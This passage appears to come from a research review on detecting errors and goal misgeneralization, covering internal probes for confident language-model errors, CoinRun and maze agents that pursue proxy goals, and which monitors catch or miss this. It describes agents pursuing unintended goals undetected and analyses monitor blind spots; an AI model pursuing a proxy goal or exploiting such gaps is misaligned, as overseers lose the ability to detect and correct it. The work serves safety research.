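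A network can also retain information in a form that is hard to use. When the unrewarded variable's share had fallen far enough, a new linear classifier took as long to learn the variable from the trained network as from an untrained one. Common methods of fitting such classifiers penalise large weights, which makes faint signals look absent. In one constructed example, shrinking the relevant differences to 3% of their size left an unpenalised classifier's score at 0.954, while a penalised one's dropped to 0.139. A badly fitted monitor may therefore miss an error even though the evidence is still in the network.

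### Reading errors from inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's intermediate features, here to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested probes on false answers to questions the model could answer correctly. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked the same question with a different prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful.

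The models gave wrong answers to 4–14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, which the researchers measured by the first token's probability, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy. "High" means above the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers, so it need not be close to 100%. Instruction tuning raised the certainty of the errors. About a fifth of them had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model, and of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned one.

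Simhi and colleagues could still recover some of the correct answers by changing a model's intermediate features while it answered. They calculated the average difference between its features for right and wrong answers, and added that difference to the features. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the model knew, but only 5–7% on questions it had answered wrongly in all six attempts.

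The probes performed much better on high-certainty errors than certainty-based methods did. Part of that gap arises because Simhi and colleagues selected these errors for their high certainty. But the probes did only slightly worse on them than on errors in general, which shows that an error can be detectable from the intermediate features even when the model's output is confident. Training the probes on more high-certainty errors improved the results by a further 1–5%, though they still missed many such errors.

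How far this extends to unfamiliar data is less clear. Probes trained with one style of prompt lost less than 5% when tested on another, even though the two styles often led the model to fail on different questions. But the questions all came from the same dataset, so these tests don't show that a probe trained on general knowledge would find errors in medical advice or computer code. Probes did worse when the researchers hadn't matched the training examples to the model's own knowledge and errors. Even where models shared the same knowledge, they differed greatly in what they got wrong, so a probe may need new training data for each model.

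Huang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They applied the last linear layer to the intermediate features to see which token scored highest at each layer. Confident right and wrong answers developed in almost the same way. In both cases, the top token pulled ahead only in the last 15% of the layers, and they saw no early sign of an error. They also report that detectors applied after training failed to isolate confident errors.

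The two results can both be true. The last linear layer shows which answer the intermediate features favour, while a probe can use any direction in them, including one that signals an error without identifying the right answer. The errors also differed. Simhi and colleagues chose questions the models could answer, whereas confident errors in Huang and colleagues' tests were most common for lesser-known subjects, which the models may never have learned about. In those cases, the correct token was rarely among the leading candidates, and probes didn't find it in the intermediate features either. The evidence that errors can be detected inside the model is therefore strongest when the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one.

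## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

A language model can contain the right answer to a question it gets wrong. Similarly, an agent that plays a video game may run past the object it was rewarded for collecting in training, even though part of its network encodes where the object is.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's network takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and outputs a probability for each available action. This rule for choosing actions is the agent's *policy*. Training raises the probability of actions that led to reward. Here, an agent's "goal" means the reward its behaviour appears to maximise.

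### When a failure counts as pursuing a goal

Langosco and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new environment, the agent must earn little of the intended reward, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some other reward than like a fixed set of reflexes. To make the second condition precise, they compare two probabilities for the path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

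$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions and $d$ over "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to observations. $\eta$ measures how plausible each one is in advance. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average.

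In a test of the definition on simulated paths through a grid, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, as did paths to its new position. Paths that mostly wandered at random had a 7% probability. This probability therefore separates competent from incompetent behaviour, but only the reward shows whether the goal was the intended one.

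Goal misgeneralization also requires a training environment that is varied enough to teach real skills and that contains a *proxy*, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

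Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun*. Their agent, trained the same way, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple script that only moved right, with or without jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The agent therefore probably collected most of its coins because they happened to lie in its path. The researchers suggest that the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

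Langosco and colleagues' agents have two outputs: an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the *value* of the current situation, meaning future reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Across 950 game images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Monitoring this estimate would not have revealed anything unusual as the agent passed the coin.

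The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to favour being at the wall.

### Decisive actions without collapse

A small model shows why an agent with the wrong goal need not be uncertain. Suppose the only actions are left and right. Let $e$ be the direction of the level's end and $c$ the direction of the coin, each 1 for right and −1 for left. The logit gap in favour of moving right is

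$$g=4.6\,\bigl[\alpha e+(1-\alpha)c\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight that the policy gives to the end of the level. In training, $e$ and $c$ are both 1, so the gap is 4.6 and the agent moves right with 99% probability whatever $\alpha$ is. Training can't distinguish one value of $\alpha$ from another. Once the agent has passed a moved coin, $c$ is −1 and the gap becomes $4.6(2\alpha-1)$.

| Weight on the level's end, $\alpha$ | Most probable action in training | Most probable action after passing the coin |
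|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 99% | Right, 99% |
| 0.75 | Right, 99% | Right, 91% |
| 0.5 | Right, 99% | None, 50% each |
| 0 | Right, 99% | Left, 99% |

Confidence drops only when the policy gives similar weight to two goals that now conflict. The agent that ignores the coin is exactly as confident as the one that turns back for it. The formula also doesn't require any features to have collapsed, since they could vary in hundreds of other directions without changing the gap.

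In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examine the action probabilities of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in or near the top-right corner of a maze. In one maze with no cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. In another, with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved right with a probability of 69%. In a third case, where the agent was already in the top-right corner, its most probable move had a probability of only about 51%. These are individual mazes, so they show that decisive behaviour can occur without the intended goal, but not how often it does.

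A monitor can also get confidence wrong when it uses these probabilities. The maze network has 15 outputs for five different effects, and seven of the outputs do nothing. If two outputs both move the agent right and each has a probability of 50%, the agent is certain to move right, but the largest probability is only 50%. The monitor has to add up the probabilities of equivalent actions before it measures confidence.

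### Two agents that run past the coin

Now take two agents with $\alpha=1$, so both ignore the coin. The *coin-tracking* agent has features $(e, c)$, but its last layer gives $c$ a weight of zero. The *coin-blind* agent has features $(e, 0)$. They behave identically in every level.

After passing a moved coin, the coin-tracking agent has features (1, −1). Its training features were always (1, 1), so a monitor that measures distance from the training features would raise an alarm at once. The coin-blind agent's features are (1, 0), as they were throughout training. Because of this feature collapse, no monitor that uses only these features can detect that the coin has moved.

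| Monitor | Coin-tracking agent | Coin-blind agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | No signal | No signal |
| Distance from the training features | Signal as the agent passes the coin | No signal |
| Probe for the coin's position in the features | Can read it | Nothing to read |
| Anomaly detector on the game screen | May notice the moved coin | May notice the moved coin |
| Check for reward at the end of the level | Signal after the mistake | Signal after the mistake |

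The probe needs training levels with the coin in different places, because $c$ never varied in the original ones.

Even for the coin-tracking agent, the distance alarm doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. An agent with $\alpha=0$ and the same features would set off the same alarm while turning back to collect the coin, because the alarm detects only that the coin is in an unusual place.

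### What trained networks register

The best evidence for something like the coin-tracking agent comes from the maze network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five squares. They placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and looked at the *decision square*, where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted which way it would go with 82% accuracy. The agent went for the cheese more often when the cheese was close on the screen, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

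The researchers found 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

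Setting a single number in one channel to a large positive value could also steer the agent, often sending it to the matching part of the maze. There are 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The agent sometimes ignored this false target, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes another channel, whose total activity is high when the path to the cheese leads up.

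This agent is a mixture of the toy cases, since it detects the cheese and sometimes acts on it. But unlike CoinRun's coin, which was always beside the same wall, the cheese varied in position over 25 squares during training, so tracking it was useful. The channels are also intermediate features, and Mini and colleagues did not test whether the final features still contained the cheese's position.

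Looking for such a feature by eye is unreliable. Trim and Grayston examined early layers of a maze network and found no activation map that responded only to the cheese. They suggest that the network had learned to ignore the cheese, but add that the resolution may have been too low or that the feature may appear only in deeper layers.

*Understanding RL Vision* reports a recognisable coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers of a network trained on CoinRun. The coin was also at the end of its training levels. In one frame, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. The shape was next to a wall, so the feature may respond more to coins in their usual surroundings than to coins elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues, whose critic did not respond to the coin, used a different network and a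 different version of the game.

The same researchers edited the network so that it would no longer respond to a feature for buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the share rose to 32.20%. The network therefore had other ways to detect buzzsaws, and a network without one clear coin feature could still represent the coin.

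They also propose that a network develops recognisable features for whatever varies in its training. They trained networks on different numbers of levels and had two people judge eight features from each. The judges found between 4% and 53% of features interpretable with 100 training levels, and between 70% and 96% with 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, a network trained with the coin always in one place is unlikely to develop a feature for the coin's position.

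### Asking a mentor for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's internal signals can reveal the problem in time. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a mentor agent on levels with moved coins, then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever a chosen signal crossed a threshold, the agent requested help and the mentor picked its next action. They compared signals by how often the agent got the coin when it requested help on a given share of steps.

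Five of the signals came from the agent's output: the highest action probability, the highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action actually taken, and the entropy of the action probabilities. The thresholds came from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, the agent might request help whenever its highest action probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

All five did better than getting no help, even when requests were rare, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there. It rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of the level. The toy model predicts this pattern if $\alpha$ is close to 1, since passing the coin doesn't make "right" less probable.

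Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to map ordinary inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the game screen and, separately, to the features from the agent's second-to-last layer.

| Source of the requests | Success at a given share of requests | When the requests came |
|---|---|---|
| The five output signals | Better than no help | Mostly at the right-hand wall |
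| Deep SVDD on the screen | Slightly better than the output signals | Not reported |
| Deep SVDD on the features | Clearly better than the output signals | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
| Random | About as good as Deep SVDD on the features | Throughout the level |

Random requests probably did well because they came early enough. If an agent spends ten steps near the coin and randomly requests help at 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance of requesting help there at least once, while an agent that waits until it reaches the wall makes no requests near the coin.

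To see how much better a monitor could be, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels themselves, which a real monitor's designers could not normally do. One learned from the screen when to hand over to the mentor, and the other learned from the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The screen-based system requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The feature-based system requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It mostly handed over near ledges, where there was often a coin that the agent might otherwise jump over.

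Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, which would make it the coin-blind agent. The evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. Requesting help near ledges worked very well, so training may not have taught the system to use a weaker coin signal even if there was one. Trinh and colleagues did not train a probe to find the coin, and they read only one layer. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the moved coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that seeing the coin had at least a small effect on the agents' behavior.

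In a larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Their systems could hand control to the expert and take it back. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, in contrast to the earlier CoinRun result.

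Danesh and colleagues also trained systems on the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 environments, systems performed better when they received the raw observation in addition to the agent's features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire easily readable signs of its own uncertainty. But their environments mostly test whether an agent copes with harder or unfamiliar tasks. Their CoinRun test, for example, changed the difficulty of the levels. An agent that lacks a skill may well be hesitant, so logit scores may look better there than they would if the agent were confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

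### Predicting a goal from the training history

A monitor could look for a particular wrong goal if its designers knew which one to expect. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) studied how training determines an agent's goal. Their agents learned to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Twelve agents learned one object each, and 96 learned a second object in a later stage of training. Further agents that had also seen distracting objects brought the total to 298.

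Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first in 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though training had not taught the agents how to make them. The researchers scored the objects for each agent, much as chess ratings score players, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73% of cases.

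Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze experiment, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows therefore depends on the setup, and a designer can't safely assume it in advance.

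Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. To predict this, Brown and Young built a simple model in which every colour and shape has a learned value. An object is described by a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that mark its features, and $w$ holds the variables that training changes. The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of it spills over to others. An object is then worth $\phi\cdot Sw$, and a stage of training moves $w$ to approximately

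$$w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\|S^\top\phi\|^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value that the training object has at the end of the stage.

For example, suppose this final value is 2 and every feature learns equally fast, with no spillover. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. When a second stage uses a black cross, the object is already worth 1 because of its shape. Training splits the missing 1 equally between the two features, raising "cross" to 1.5 and "black" to 0.5. The black cross is now worth 2, but the red cross is worth 2.5. The model predicts that an agent choosing between them would take the red cross 62% of the time, even though the second stage rewarded it only for black ones. "Black" also gained half as much value as it would have without the first stage.

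Brown and Young found that features that appeared in both training stages gained extra value, and that this held back the value of new features. Their model beat the alternatives they tried, including when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. All the agents had the same kind of network and task, with one run for each training history. The study didn't test any monitor, but it suggests that designers can learn a good deal about an agent's goal from its training history and well-chosen tests.

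### What "collapse" means in a policy

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. If the actions are discrete, the policy is a classifier whose classes are actions such as "left" and "right". Neural collapse would then mean that all the screens where the demonstrator goes right end up with the same features. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) draws on neural collapse research to study clustering in the visual features of control policies. If the clustering were complete, even on new screens, the final features would encode only the chosen action. A monitor could then learn no more about the coin from those features than from the action itself.

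The CoinRun agents' representations may not collapse as far, because the actor and critic share most of one network and estimating future reward takes more information than choosing the next action. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a reward of 10 is worth 9.90 at a distance of ten steps and 9.05 at a hundred. The shared layers therefore need different features for screens at different distances from the reward, even if both call for "right". But the distance to the wall is enough to tell these screens apart, so training the critic doesn't require the network to keep information about the coin.

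*Rank loss* is a different kind of collapse, in which an agent's features come to vary in fewer directions as training goes on, regardless of the actions. Researchers study it alongside loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to learn new things. Rank loss doesn't determine whether an agent still represents the coin, because the agent could lose most of its directions and keep the one for the coin, or keep hundreds and lose that one. Brown and Young note that the persistence of early goals is consistent with known plasticity effects, but they did not measure the rank of the features. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Trinh and colleagues measured either kind of collapse in their CoinRun agents. The coin experiments are evidence that agents can pursue a wrong goal unnoticed, but they don't connect this to late-stage compression.

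### Telling one goal from another

Even a perfect novelty alarm would detect only that the coin had moved. To find out whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, its designers need cases where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions.

Training on such cases also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and raising that percentage reduced it further. In the maze, they expanded the region around the corner where the cheese could appear. The agents improved as the region grew, but kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

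If few levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, ordinary training may fail to remove the proxy. Suppose 1% of levels separate the goals, and an agent that follows the proxy earns 0 in those and 1 in all the others. Its average reward is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average can leave the proxy in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the agent's reward. Regret is 1 in the separating levels, so a method that looks for the levels with the highest regret will keep returning to them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on average reward but not training that minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy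 that the theorem describes. They also need a source of levels that includes some separating ones.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to come up with those cases. They showed it 300 runs of a partly trained maze agent and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart, and suggested varying the location. They then ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a new reward function on these preferences.

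Training resumed in the original mazes with this new reward. The additional training improved results on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten sizes of training region, but not when the cheese was always in the same place during training. In that case, going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same behaviour in every training maze, so even a good reward function gives both the same reward.

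A person can also settle the question directly if a system presents the right choice. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI to compare the training levels with 50 new ones, without any rewards from the new levels. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. Without a human choice, an agent pursuing the average of the two goals collected it in 65.42%.

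Some policies are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about nearby squares of a grid. The goal was always in the top-right corner during training, and the tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that layout rather than to find the goal. Tests confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal was moved. Getting stuck is a failure of skill rather than competent pursuit of another goal, but reading the tree would reveal either problem. A network with millions of weights can't be read this way, although the cheese channels of Mini and colleagues offer a partial substitute. A monitor could compare the cheese location encoded in those channels with where the agent is heading.

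Behaviour alone can be enough once the goals separate. The definition of Langosco and colleagues also gives a probability for each possible goal, given the path so far:

$$p(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Suppose the coin and the end of the level start out as equally plausible goals. The agent has passed the coin and keeps moving right. Each step to the right has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the end of the level, and 0.1 if it is the coin. After three steps, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the end of the level, well before the agent reaches the wall. In an ordinary training level, both goals give every step the same probability, so the odds would stay even after any number of steps. The method also requires a list of candidate goals that includes the real one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is generally hard to draw up, and that the calculation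 quickly becomes impractical in large environments.
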